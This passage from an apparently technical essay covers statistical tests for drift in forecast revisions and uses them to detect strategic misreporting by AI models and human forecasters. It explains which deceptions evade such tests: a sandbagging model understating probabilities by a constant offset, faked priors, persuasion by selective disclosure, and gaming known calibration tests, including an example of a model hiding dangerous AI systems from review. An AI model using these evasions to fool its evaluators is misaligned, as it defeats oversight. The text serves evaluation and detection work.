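instead of zero. If credences have a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions and the reading errors one of 0.05, that is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. Each squared revision also includes two reading errors, which add 2σ² to excess movement, or 0.005 per step in this example. The fall in uncertainty is unaffected on average, because the errors bias the starting and final uncertainty equally.

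Reading errors distort the regression on the previous revision even more. If only the reading errors change, its slope converges to −1/2. The errors only make the average revision less precise.

To correct the Martingale Score, Akke and colleagues bring in the reading before the current one:

M̃ = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The error in bₜ₋₁ appears in neither bₜ nor bₜ₊₁, so it cannot create a false link between bₜ₋₁ and the revision from bₜ to bₜ₊₁. This formula needs three readings, but comparing a model's belief before and after reasoning gives only two. In that case, an evaluator could have two judges read the starting belief independently, then use one reading to calculate the revision and the other in place of bₜ₋₁.

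To estimate the correction for excess movement, Akke and colleagues multiply each revision by the previous one. The two revisions share one reading error, with opposite signs, so for a coherent reporter the product averages −σ², where σ² is the variance of the reading error. Multiplying that average by −2 gives an estimate of the 2σ² to subtract. If the estimate is negative, they subtract nothing.

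They checked both corrections on a simulated perfect Bayesian in 300 runs, adding about as much noise as they had measured in the judge's readings of real models. The uncorrected slope was −0.0352, close to the −0.0397 that the formula predicts, and would have wrongly suggested that the Bayesian was overreacting. The corrected slope was +0.0021 (95% confidence interval −0.0029 to +0.0068). Excess movement fell from +0.0241 to −0.0013, again with an interval that includes zero. The corrections also worked when many of the beliefs were close to 0% or 100%, where errors can't be symmetrical.

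The simulation tested only a reporter with no faults, so it cannot show how much real overreaction the corrections would hide. The subtraction for excess movement could hide some. If a model jumps too far and reverses itself the following week, the product of its consecutive revisions is negative, and the correction removes part of that fault as if it were noise. Both corrections also assume that reading errors don't persist, but a judge that mistakes a confident writing style for certainty will probably make the same error every time. But noise of the kind modelled here lowers the Martingale Score, so it cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

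Augenblick and Rabin point out that large random swings may be part of the belief itself, in which case they are a fault to detect. An evaluator can measure the judge's noise separately from the model's by having the judge read the same text several times, and can measure the model's noise by asking it the same question several times with the same evidence.

Rounding seems to matter less. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding reports to the nearest 5% raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction from 1 to 1.001, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.094, though the direction of the effect varied with the set-up. In Lahiri and Zhao's survey data, 37% of the revisions to growth forecasts were zero, partly because the survey rounds its numbers. When Lahiri and Zhao allowed for small revisions that rounding had hidden, the slopes hardly changed.

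### Checking every week

A test with a fixed sample size and a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the evaluator runs it once. An evaluator who repeats it every week and stops at the first significant result will accuse an honest reporter much more often, and almost certainly will if the testing continues long enough.

Betting avoids this. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, describes a player called Sceptic who starts with one unit of play money and bets against a forecaster at the forecaster's own prices. Each bet must be fair at those prices, and Sceptic may never go into debt. Sceptic needn't wait for outcomes, because Vovk borrows the futures contract from finance, in which traders settle up whenever the price changes. An evaluator can therefore bet on revisions. The capital K changes each week by the rule

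Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ × [1 + sₜ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)]

where sₜ is a stake that the evaluator chooses before seeing the next report. A positive stake is a bet on a rise. The stake must lie between −1/(1 − pₜ) and 1/pₜ, so that even a move to 0% or 100% can't push the capital below zero. If the reports are a martingale, the expected value of the factor in square brackets is 1. Statisticians call a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested an *e-value*.

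If a reporter's stated probabilities are a martingale, the chance that the capital ever reaches some level c is at most 1/c, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. An evaluator who makes an accusation only when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing such a reporter, however often the evaluator checks. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) applies the same rule to weather forecasts and their outcomes, without fixing a sample size in advance.

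For the programming test, the largest permitted bet on a rise means buying a ticket at 20 cents and holding it until the price reaches 40. That doubles the money, and no other strategy could have earned more. By Ville's inequality, a doubling can happen to an honest reporter up to half the time, which matches the earlier calculation. Vovk suggests a scale devised by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which a capital between 1 and about 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention". If the capital doubled on each of five programming tests in a row, it would reach 32, which is very strong evidence on that scale.

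*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) lets the analyst stop at any time and treat the current capital as the measure of evidence, provided they specified the strategy in advance. Vovk also allows Sceptic to improvise, as long as Sceptic places each bet before the report it concerns.

A bettor's capital grows only if the bets match the drift. Someone who always bets that the stated probabilities will rise, for example, will lose money if they drift down. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes choosing a way to bet as choosing an alternative to the hypothesis being tested. *Bet on Features* (2026) audits forecasters with bets that depend on chosen features of each case. An evaluator could similarly bet on a rise only when a question concerns the model's own abilities.

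Multiplying the weekly gains is valid if each bet settles before the next one begins. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) reports that the simple product generally fails for longer horizons, where the bets overlap, and that one repair severely reduces the test's power. An evaluator who bet every Monday on the report four weeks later would have this problem. If several questions are open at once, the evaluator can divide the money among them and add the results, which keeps the total fair however closely the questions are related.

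### How many revisions are enough?

Suppose a model's revisions drift upward by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. An evaluator using the average revision and the usual 5% threshold wants an 80% chance of detecting this. The average of n independent revisions has a standard error of 0.08/√n, and it counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. It will pass that mark 80% of the time if the true drift lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The drift of 0.02 must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

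n = (2.80 × 0.08 / 0.02)² ≈ 125

Detecting a drift half as large would take four times as many revisions, about 500 instead of about 125. With the original drift and reports near 50%, an evaluator who always made the largest permitted bet on a rise would need a little over 110 revisions on average to reach a capital of 20, though some runs would take much longer.

The figure of 125 is also valid only if the revisions include no rare, large falls. The squares of 125 such revisions add up to about 0.85, well short of the 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend for their test, so it would be wise to collect several hundred.

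Related questions provide less evidence than unrelated ones because the same news moves their probabilities together. Suppose the evaluator asks about five similar systems every week, and revisions made in the same week have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. The 125 revisions give about as much precision as 42 independent ones. To match 125 independent revisions, the evaluator needs about 375, which takes 75 weeks instead of 25. Akke and colleagues had 673,702 readings of their models' beliefs, but from only six datasets. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole datasets first, so that they would not treat thousands of readings from one dataset as independent.

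Averaging over questions can also hide drift completely. Suppose a model understates its chance of passing tests of dangerous abilities and overstates its chance of passing tests of good behaviour, then corrects both forecasts as results come in. Its forecasts for dangerous abilities rise by 3 points per revision, and those for good behaviour fall by 3. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of revision, the average is zero. The evaluator can recover the drift by reversing the sign of each revision on questions where the suspected aim would make the forecasts fall, which brings the average to 3 points.

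Augenblick and Rabin's test for a preferred answer p*, such as a user's own estimate, replaces one half with p*. The evaluator averages the product (pₜ − p*)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁). The product is positive when a report moves toward p*, and it should average zero for a martingale.

The evaluator must choose the signs, or p*, before looking at the revisions. If the evaluator instead picked each sign to make its product with the revision positive, the result would be the average size of the revisions. For normally distributed revisions with a standard deviation of 0.08 and no drift, that average is about 0.064, more than three times the real drift in the sample-size example.

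## Which kinds of misreporting leave drift, and which do not?

To choose the signs of the revisions in advance, an evaluator needs to know what path of reports each motive would produce. Suppose the reporter's credence in week t is cₜ and it states pₜ = cₜ + mₜ, where mₜ is the distortion. If the credences are a martingale, their expected change is zero, so the expected revision is just the expected change in the distortion:

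E[pₜ₊₁ − pₜ] = E[mₜ₊₁ − mₜ]

A reporter that understates a probability by 20 points this week and by 16 next week will raise its stated probability by 4 points on average. Understating the probability by 20 points every week misleads the listener more but produces no drift.

The distortion ends when the question resolves, because the true answer replaces the last report. The expected change from the first report to the outcome is therefore c₀ − p₀. If the first report is 20 points too low, the number will rise by 20 points on average by resolution. The motive for misreporting affects when the rise comes and whether anyone can predict it from the earlier reports.

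### Small steps toward a target

Suppose the evaluator who starts at 15% and would dismiss a sudden report of 40% adopts any report within five points of the current view. A model aiming for 40% will then report 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. If its credence was 40% all along, the distortion shrinks from −20 points to zero, and the report doesn't change on average when the answers come in. If its credence was 25%, the distortion goes from −5 points to +15, and the report falls by 15 points on average when the answers come in. Until then, the two records are identical. The average revision, or the test built around a preferred answer p*, would detect the climb in both cases, but neither could show whether the model was leading the evaluator toward the truth or away from it.

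The model can make the climb harder to detect by spreading it over more weeks. If ordinary news moves its credence by about 8 points a week, the resulting change has a standard deviation of 18 points over five weeks and 36 over twenty. An evaluator would need about 6 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point climb over five weeks, and about 25 if the climb took twenty.

All this assumes that the evaluator takes the reports at face value. An evaluator who knew the plan would interpret a report of 20% in the first week as 40%.

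A reporter may also have private evidence and reveal it slowly, perhaps because it wants people to keep consulting it. Suppose everyone else's credence is 50% on every question, and the evidence puts the reporter's at 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the other half. It reports 60%, 70% and 80% on the first group and 40%, 30% and 20% on the second. The average revision is zero because the two groups cancel, and nobody without the evidence can predict the first move. But each later move repeats the one before it, so the regression on the previous revision would easily detect the pattern.

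### Smoothing

In the blog post *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, Christiano (2018) describes a forecaster, Bob, who gave a recession a 75% chance in January and by February believes the chance is 50%. If Bob says 50%, he looks as if he is backing down, and he loses most of the credit if the recession comes. If he stays at 75%, he risks a second bad forecast. So he says 70%, and anyone who knows his habits can expect his forecast to fall further.

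Suppose that every week a reporter closes a fraction k of the gap between its last report and its present credence:

pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + k(cₜ − pₜ₋₁)

The revision dₜ is k times the gap, which leaves a fraction 1 − k of the gap open. By the following week, news has changed the credence by eₜ₊₁, so the new gap is (1 − k)(cₜ − pₜ₋₁) + eₜ₊₁. The reporter again closes a fraction k of it, which gives

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)dₜ + k eₜ₊₁

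The credences are a martingale, so the news is uncorrelated with earlier revisions and the slope in Nordhaus's regression is 1 − k. If the news is about equally variable from week to week, 1 − k is also the correlation between one revision and the next (the autocorrelation). An honest reporter has k = 1, so its autocorrelation is zero.

Bob closed 5 points of a 25-point gap, so his k is 0.2 and his autocorrelation is 0.8. Without further news, he will report 66% and then 62.8%. An evaluator who has estimated k from his other forecasts can undo the smoothing by dividing the 5-point revision by 0.2. This gives a 25-point gap, so Bob must believe 50%.

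Smoothing makes a reporter look steady. Over a long series, the standard deviation of the revisions is √(k/(2 − k)) times an honest reporter's, or one third for Bob. But heavy smoothing is easy to detect. By the usual approximation, an evaluator needs about 31 pairs of revisions to detect an autocorrelation of 0.5, and nearly 800 to detect one of 0.1.

Bob is lying if he believes 50% and says 70%, since he has already updated and is misreporting the result. But the same incentive could instead bias his beliefs, so that he sincerely arrives at 70%. Christiano expected unconscious bias more often than deliberate misstatement. Both cases leave the same record, but only the first is strategic misreporting. The second is an *honest error*, meaning that Bob's report matches his credence but he updated incorrectly.

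It seems natural to dismiss the first Bob, or at least to stop trusting him, while the second might improve if someone showed him the pattern. Christiano considers social disapproval of sluggish updating as a remedy, but worries that forecasters would respond by not updating at all. In the formula, k would fall to zero, and the evaluator would have no revisions to use as evidence.

### What a reputation rewards

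Economists have asked when a forecaster who wants to look competent will behave like Bob. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who makes a series of investment decisions while others judge how good the manager's information is. A manager with good information has reason to make large changes, so a new manager exaggerates changes to look well informed. Later, a large change would suggest that the earlier decisions were wrong, so an experienced manager changes too little.

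A forecaster with the same motive would overreact at first, which tends to produce reversals, and smooth its revisions later, which produces momentum. A single regression on all the revisions might have a slope near zero, so early and late revisions are worth fitting separately.

*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies experts who each receive two private signals about a yes-or-no question and report after each signal. Once the answer is known, a market pays each expert according to the probability that the expert is able. Able experts receive more accurate signals and, in the cases studied, have more reason to trust the second signal over the first.

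Suppose half of the experts are able. Their first signal is right 70% of the time and their second 90%, while a less able expert's signals are each right 60% of the time. If the market expects everyone to report the latest signal, Bayes' theorem gives these reputations:

| First report | Second report | Probability that the expert is able |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64% |
| Wrong | Right | 53% |
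| Right | Wrong | 23% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16% |

A less able expert with two conflicting signals thinks the two answers are equally likely. Repeating the first report leads to 64% if the first signal is right and 16% if the second is, an average of 40%. Switching leads to 23% or 53% in the same two cases, an average of 38%, so this expert gains slightly by repeating. An able expert with the same signals is 79% sure of the second one, so they expect 47% from switching and 26% from repeating.

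The less able expert becomes more reluctant to switch answers after learning that a colleague's first report matched. The expected reputation from repeating the first answer rises to 47%, and that from switching falls to 33%. The first answer is now more likely to be correct, but the conflicting evidence goes unreported. Lukyanov finds that, under certain conditions, a platform should reveal only some agreements before the experts revise, and no disagreements. Experts who are told nothing then have some reason to suspect disagreement, which makes it easier for them to switch. In one worked case, this yields about three more correct decisions per thousand than revealing everything.

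If an expert keeps repeating their first report, there are no revisions to test for drift. The evidence they withheld shows up only when the answer is known.

### Distortions that cancel

The simplest distortion that leaves no drift is a *constant offset*, which shifts every report by the same amount. If a model always states 15 points less than its credence, the 15 points cancel when the evaluator subtracts one report from the next. The average revision, the regression on the previous revision, the Martingale Score and excess movement are all the same as for an honest reporter, provided the evaluator stops before the question resolves. A sandbagging model that understates its own chance of success by a constant amount would therefore pass all four tests.

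More generally, if the report is a fixed straight-line function of the credence, pₜ = a + b·cₜ, its expected change is b times the credence's expected change, which is zero. Hedging has this form. A forecaster that always goes only halfway from 50% to its credence would state 65% when its credence is 80%, and its revisions would be half the size of honest ones but no more predictable. Exaggeration has the same form, with b greater than 1.

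Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, show how reputation and competition can distort forecasts. If the market expects honest forecasts, a forecaster who wants to seem well informed shades their forecast toward what everyone already believed. Once the market allows for this, forecasts are no longer shaded but become vague. In a contest where only the best forecast wins a prize, forecasters exaggerate their differences from one another, because those who agree with the crowd would have to share the prize.

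A fixed offset can cause drift near 0% or 100%, because stated probabilities cannot go past those limits. Suppose the model that subtracts 15 points has a credence of 20%, which will move to 30% or 10% with equal chances. It states 5% now, and will state 15% in the first case but 0% in the second, because it cannot state −5%. Those two reports average 7.5%, so the expected rise is 2.5 points. An evaluator who suspects an offset should therefore look for drift in the lowest reports, or in the highest ones if the suspected offset is upward.

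A report that never changes gives an evaluator even less evidence of misreporting. It satisfies the martingale condition until the results arrive, as did the reporter who said 30% every week about tests that systems passed 60% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't want to wait can supply strong evidence and check whether the report moves. For example, the reported probability should change after the reporter learns that a system has passed nine tenths of a test.

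A more careful liar could invent a prior and then update it correctly, like the dishonest reporter that stated 40% when it knew the right figure was 70%. Updating by Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting point, so the stated odds remain two sevenths of the true odds after every study. For example, a favourable study that raises the true credence from 70% to 86% raises the stated one from 40% to 64%.

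A model that pretends to have a mistaken prior leaves drift that the average revision can detect, but an honest reporter who had that prior would leave the same drift. If the model now reports 40% and the evaluator asks what it expects to report next week, it can answer "40%, on average", which is the right answer for the reporter it is pretending to be. The pretence becomes harder to maintain only as resolved cases accumulate, because an honest reporter would learn from them.

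### Talk that a rational listener discounts

So far, the listeners have believed what they heard. Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a listener who knows the speaker's motive. Economists call the talk in such models *cheap*, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by saying it and the listener cannot check it. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys the model and its successors.

Suppose a model's credence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. The evaluator tries to minimize the squared error of its estimate of that credence, while the model tries to minimize the estimate's squared error from a target 10 points higher. If the evaluator took the reports literally, the model would add 10 points. An evaluator who expected this would subtract 10, and the model would then add 20. Each correction would prompt a larger exaggeration, so the reports could not reliably convey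 the model's exact credence.

Suppose the model instead sends a cruder message, "low" if its credence is below 30% and "high" otherwise. The evaluator then estimates 15% or 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a credence of exactly 30%, the model would like the evaluator to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 30% it prefers "low", and above 30% it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie about which range its credence is in.

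The evaluator hears "low" 30% of the time and "high" 70% of the time, so its average estimate is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 65% = 50%, the same as its starting estimate. If the model stated "15%" and "65%" instead of "low" and "high", its reports would be calibrated and free of drift. The conflict of interest leaves the evaluator with less information but produces no bias to detect.

Crawford and Sobel prove that any such conflict limits the expert to a finite number of ranges. This number can be larger when the two sides' interests are closer. In this example, an expert who prefers a bias of 25 points or more can send no useful message. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything the expert says.

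Repeated dealings can give an expert a reason to tell the truth, as Valsecchi notes in discussing a 1985 model by Sobel. In that model, the listener does not know whether the expert is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can answer routine questions truthfully until there is a question worth lying about. Any test that averages over all the series would miss a single false one that came after two hundred honest ones.

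### Persuasion without drift

In cheap talk, the expert decides what to say after learning the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a sender who commits beforehand to a rule for what the listener will learn. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty.

If the prosecutor always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge correctly assigns each a 50% probability of guilt and convicts them all. The other 40 are certainly innocent.

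The judge knows the rule and updates perfectly, but still convicts twice as many people as they would if the prosecutor revealed everything. The judge's belief is nonetheless a martingale, because it goes to 50% with probability 0.6 and to zero with probability 0.4, which averages to the 30% it started at. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the only limit on the distribution of later beliefs a sender can produce is that its average must equal the starting belief. Since that condition rules out predictable drift, the listener's drift can never reveal the sender's gain.

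A reporter that wants to release private information slowly can use the same method. The reporter whose credence is 80% on half of its questions and 20% on the rest could start by stating 60% on two thirds of the first group and one third of the second, and 40% on all the others. Among the questions at 60%, its true credence is 80% on two thirds and 20% on one third, which averages to 60%. The next week it states its true credences. Nobody without the private evidence could have predicted these revisions, whereas the simple climb from 50% to 80% was easy to predict.

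But the reporter had to move its listener's beliefs in the wrong direction on a third of the questions, much as a trader in a prediction market may bluff by first betting against what the trader believes. The reporter also knows which revisions are coming, so it would have to lie again if the evaluator asked what it expects to report next week.

### Passing a test in ignorance

Could a better test, perhaps one that waits for outcomes, catch every strategic reporter? Many papers study a related problem, which Pomatto (2021) describes as distinguishing a true expert, who knows the probabilities and reports them, from a strategic forecaster, who knows nothing and wants to pass the test. Each day, the forecaster gives a probability for a new event, such as rain.

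*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a simple example in which a tester compares the average forecast of rain with the share of days on which it rained. An ignorant forecaster says 50% on the first day. On each later day, it says 100% if its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% if they add up to more. Whatever the weather, the two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the averages differ by at most half a percentage point.

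A calibration test is stricter, because it compares forecasts with frequencies separately at each stated probability. No fixed rule can always pass, because it might rain on exactly the days when the rule gives rain less than a 50% chance. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can pass with high probability on any sequence of weather.

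Sandroni (2003) extended this to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and passes a true expert with, say, 95% probability. An ignorant forecaster can also pass such a test with 95% probability, whatever happens. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew nature's probabilities could pass with 95% probability by reporting them. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games with two opposed players, then guarantees a randomised strategy that lets a forecaster who doesn't know them do just as well.

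More data doesn't help. Olszewski and Sandroni prove nearly the same result for tests that may run forever, provided the tests use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, which are all that the evaluator's usual record contains.

These theorems concern a new event each day. An ignorant reporter has an even easier job when it reports repeatedly on one open question. It can toss a coin every week to decide whether to move its report up or down by two percentage points. Until the question resolves, its revisions will be as unpredictable as an expert's.

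### Ways around the theorems

Olszewski and Sandroni's result no longer holds if the forecaster must provide a whole theory at the start, stating what it would forecast after every possible history. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of such theories that rarely rejects the true one and that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. Human experts seldom provide whole theories, but an evaluator can give copies of an AI model different invented histories and see what each copy reports. However, the existing tests are too demanding to run, and a model might recognise that the histories are invented.

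An evaluator might also know something about the process, such as that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as when someone repeatedly tosses the same bent coin. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that, in this case, a test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can resist manipulation, but not if the amount of data is limited.

Comparing forecasters is more practical. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, and separately Feinberg and Stewart, published tests that do this in 2008. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and one forecaster always says 50% while another says 90% on some days and 10% on others. Both may be calibrated, but if it rains on 90% of the days when the second forecaster says 90%, the first forecaster's 50% was wrong on those days. Feinberg and Stewart call this kind of comparison cross-calibration. It requires at least one informed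 forecaster who reports honestly, so two copies of the same model with the same motive to misreport would not be enough.

The remaining option is to limit how much the forecaster can compute. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) first show that a forecaster with no knowledge of what it is forecasting cannot pass every test that takes somewhat more computation than its own forecasts. Their proof builds a sequence of outcomes, each of which the forecaster gave at most a 50% chance. After ten outcomes, the forecaster has given the whole sequence a probability below 0.1%.

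They then describe a simple test that would defeat ignorant forecasters, even those with a lot of computing power. The outcomes, a string of zeros and ones, may encode a large number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the correct factors appear and it had given them less than, say, a 5% chance after seeing the number. A true expert fails less than 5% of the time. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give the correct factors at least a 5% chance for any number. Anyone could then factor the number by drawing guesses from its forecasts, usually within a few dozen tries. In a more elaborate version, the ignorant forecaster would have to solve PSPACE-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

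These two results matter only if such problems are hard, and AI systems overturned several hardness assumptions in October 2026. The best known was the exponential time hypothesis, about the logic problem 3-SAT, but Fortnow and Vohra did not rely on it. Fortnow explains in his post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new 3-SAT algorithm is still far from polynomial time and gives no new results for some other famous hard problems.

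Factoring has become easier too. Faisal's *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026) reports a November proof of a factoring method that improves on the best proven result from 1992, but the new method still takes more than polynomial time. Rumours of a much faster method followed, though Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) had found no published evidence for them by 30 November. A fast method for PSPACE-hard problems would also solve every problem in NP quickly, but Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reports that P versus NP was still open on 3 December. So the assumptions behind the two results have not been refuted or proved so far.

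Sandroni's theorem still seems to matter for an evaluator who uses ordinary tests, even though Fortnow and Vohra conclude that it may have little relevance to practical forecasters. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that researchers have found a polynomial-time strategy for gaming every calibration test, so a language model would not need to factor numbers to game one.

Keeping the choice of test secret would help. The theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test, and *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that no single forecasting algorithm can satisfy all computationally efficient checks at once.

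### What passing costs

A test may limit how much a strategic reporter gains even if the reporter can pass it. Suppose 40 of 100 AI systems have a dangerous ability. A model can identify all 40 and aims to help as many systems as possible escape further review, which requires a stated probability of 10% or less. If nobody checks the outcomes, it can report 10% for all 100.

If the model's reports must be calibrated, only one in ten of the systems it puts at 10% may be dangerous. It can therefore hide fewer than 7 of the 40 dangerous systems, or about one in six, among the 60 harmless ones. It must report 100% for the other 33 or so, because it has no harmless systems left to mix in with them. A test of revisions before resolution imposes no such limit, because a model that reported 10% for all 100 systems and never revised would pass it.

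*Costly Miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) studies a platform that sends forecasts to a customer and is penalized when its stated probabilities differ from the true ones. If the penalty is high, the platform can still choose what to reveal, but its stated probabilities match the true ones. It can then do exactly as well as a sender who commits to a rule in advance, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. If the penalty is low, the platform uses more distinct forecasts and the customer responds less to them, so the platform loses some of its influence.

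The table lists the path that each motive produces and the test most likely to detect it.

| Motive | Path of the reports | Test that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Move a listener to a target by small steps | Steady climb or fall, with a reversal at resolution if the target was false | Average revision with signs chosen in advance, or the test built around p* |
| Release private information in equal steps | Repeated moves in the direction of the first | Regression on the previous revision |
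| Look steady | Small revisions with autocorrelation 1 − k | Regression on the previous revision |
| Look talented at first and consistent later | Reversals early, momentum late | The same regression, fitted separately to early and late revisions |
| Understate every probability equally | Honest revisions around a level that is too low | Calibration after resolution, or average revision among the lowest reports |
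| Hedge, or stand out from a crowd | Honest revisions, uniformly shrunk or enlarged | Calibration after resolution |
| Avoid admitting a mistake | No revisions | Response to strong new evidence, or calibration after resolution |
| Pass off a lie as a mistaken prior | Correct updating, with drift toward the truth | Average revision, which cannot separate the lie from honest error |
| Persuade by choosing what to reveal | Calibrated reports without drift | Cross-calibration against a better-informed forecaster |
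| Appear informed while knowing nothing | Random revisions, or forecasts designed for a known test | Cross-calibration, or a test that the reporter did not expect |

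## What has drift shown about human forecasters?

Economists have looked for predictable drift in the forecasts of people whose motives are fairly well known. Most of these people forecast amounts, such as next year's economic growth, rather than probabilities. The martingale condition still applies if they state expected values, because today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might make tomorrow. But the limit on how far a single series of probabilities can move does not apply to amounts. Augenblick and Rabin point out that repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 are very unlikely if the outcome must be 0 or 1, but can be quite ordinary if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Studies of amounts therefore test the direction of revisions and errors over many forecasts.

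### The analysts' walk-down

Analysts at banks and brokers forecast the earnings per share of the companies they follow. Their forecasts tend to start too high and then fall, often to slightly below what the company announces. The suspected motive is that managers who plan to sell shares after the announcement want a forecast the company can beat. Investors reward a company for beating the latest forecast, regardless of how analysts arrived at it. Managers can hint to analysts that their forecast is too high, and analysts have reasons to cooperate.

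*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) tested this explanation on American forecasts from 1984 to 2001. For each company, it measured the gap between the median forecast and actual earnings as a share of the stock price. In every period examined, the typical early forecast was too high and fell as the announcement approached. It fell below actual earnings only in the 1990s, and then by only about a cent a share.

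The managers' incentives had also grown by then. Stock options made up almost half of chief executives' pay by 1994. By 1997, about 80% of firms barred insiders from trading at certain times before an announcement, which pushed their sales into the weeks just after it.

Many other things changed in the 1990s, so comparing companies is a more useful test. In 35,287 of the 53,653 company-quarters that Richardson and colleagues studied, insiders were net sellers of stock in the 20 trading days after the earnings announcement. Companies met or beat the final forecast in 66% of those quarters and 54% of the others. When a quarter began with a forecast that was too high, analysts lowered it to a beatable level by the end in 27% of cases where insiders then sold and 21% where they did not. After adjusting for company size, growth and profitability, the probability of a beatable forecast was still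 21% higher where insiders sold.

The insiders sold after the announcement, so some of the link could run the other way, with managers selling because their company beat its forecast and its share price rose. Richardson and colleagues also could not observe what managers told analysts. If managers did talk the forecasts down, the analysts may have believed them, in which case the drift reflects the managers' motives rather than the analysts'.

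The same walk-down appears among forecasters with much less reason to please anyone. Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng (2021), in *On the Origins of Forecast Walk-Downs*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Philadelphia Fed asks about 35 economists each quarter for their forecasts and publishes the answers without names. From 1985 to 2015, the economists' average forecast of a quarter's economic growth started too high and fell as the quarter approached. The forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for setting interest rates followed the same pattern.

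Patatoukas and colleagues attribute this to recessions, which arrive abruptly and are harder to foresee than recoveries. In the half of quarters with slower growth, growth was 2.31 percentage points below the forecast on average, while in the faster half it was 1.16 points above. The average revision was −1.29 points in the slower half and −0.23 in the faster half. Sorting quarters by outcome should make even perfect forecasts fall in the slower half and rise in the faster half. These forecasts fell slightly in the faster half too, so unforeseen recessions do not seem to be the whole explanation.

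Another innocent possibility is that some economists report the most likely figure instead of the expected value. Suppose growth has an 80% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being −2%. The expected value is 2%, so an economist who reports 3% will have to lower the forecast by one point on average.

The state of the economy also affects company earnings. Patatoukas and colleagues found that revisions to growth forecasts account for nearly half of the variation over time in revisions to total earnings forecasts. The walk-down was about twice as steep in industries that depend on the business cycle (13.2%) as in those that don't (6.4%). They show that a walk-down alone is poor evidence for the explanation involving managers and analysts, though they do not reject that explanation. The comparison between companies whose insiders sold and those whose insiders bought is stronger evidence,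 since both groups faced the same economy.

In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar looked for a sign of strategy that didn't depend on drift. They used the fact that analysts publish both a recommendation to buy, hold or sell a company's stock and a forecast of its earnings. An analyst who sincerely thinks too well of the company will be too positive in both. A strategic analyst has reason to pair a positive recommendation with a modest forecast, because a "buy" encourages small investors to purchase the stock, while a modest forecast is easier for the company's managers to beat.

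Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that this combination of positive recommendations and cautious forecasts was common, and more common among analysts with stronger incentives to mislead. For example, analysts whose employer had handled a company's share sales gave it more positive recommendations than other analysts did, but less optimistic forecasts. That pattern is hard to explain by simple overoptimism. The method requires two statements that an honest error would bias in the same direction but the suspected motive would bias in opposite directions.

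### Biases that don't pay

Forecasters may also have a motive for a bias that they turn out not to show. *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (Ehrbeck and Waldmann, 1996) starts from the idea that clients judge forecasters by the pattern of their forecasts before the outcome is known. A weak forecaster should then give up some accuracy to imitate the patterns of able ones. For instance, if able forecasters make small revisions because their first forecasts need little correction, a weak forecaster should revise too little.

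The data contradicted these models. The forecasts were biased, but in directions typical of forecasters with large errors. Imitating the least accurate forecasters would not improve anyone's reputation, so Ehrbeck and Waldmann thought mistakes in reasoning were a better explanation. Their result counts against the strategic models they built, but forecasters with some other motive might still have produced these forecasts.

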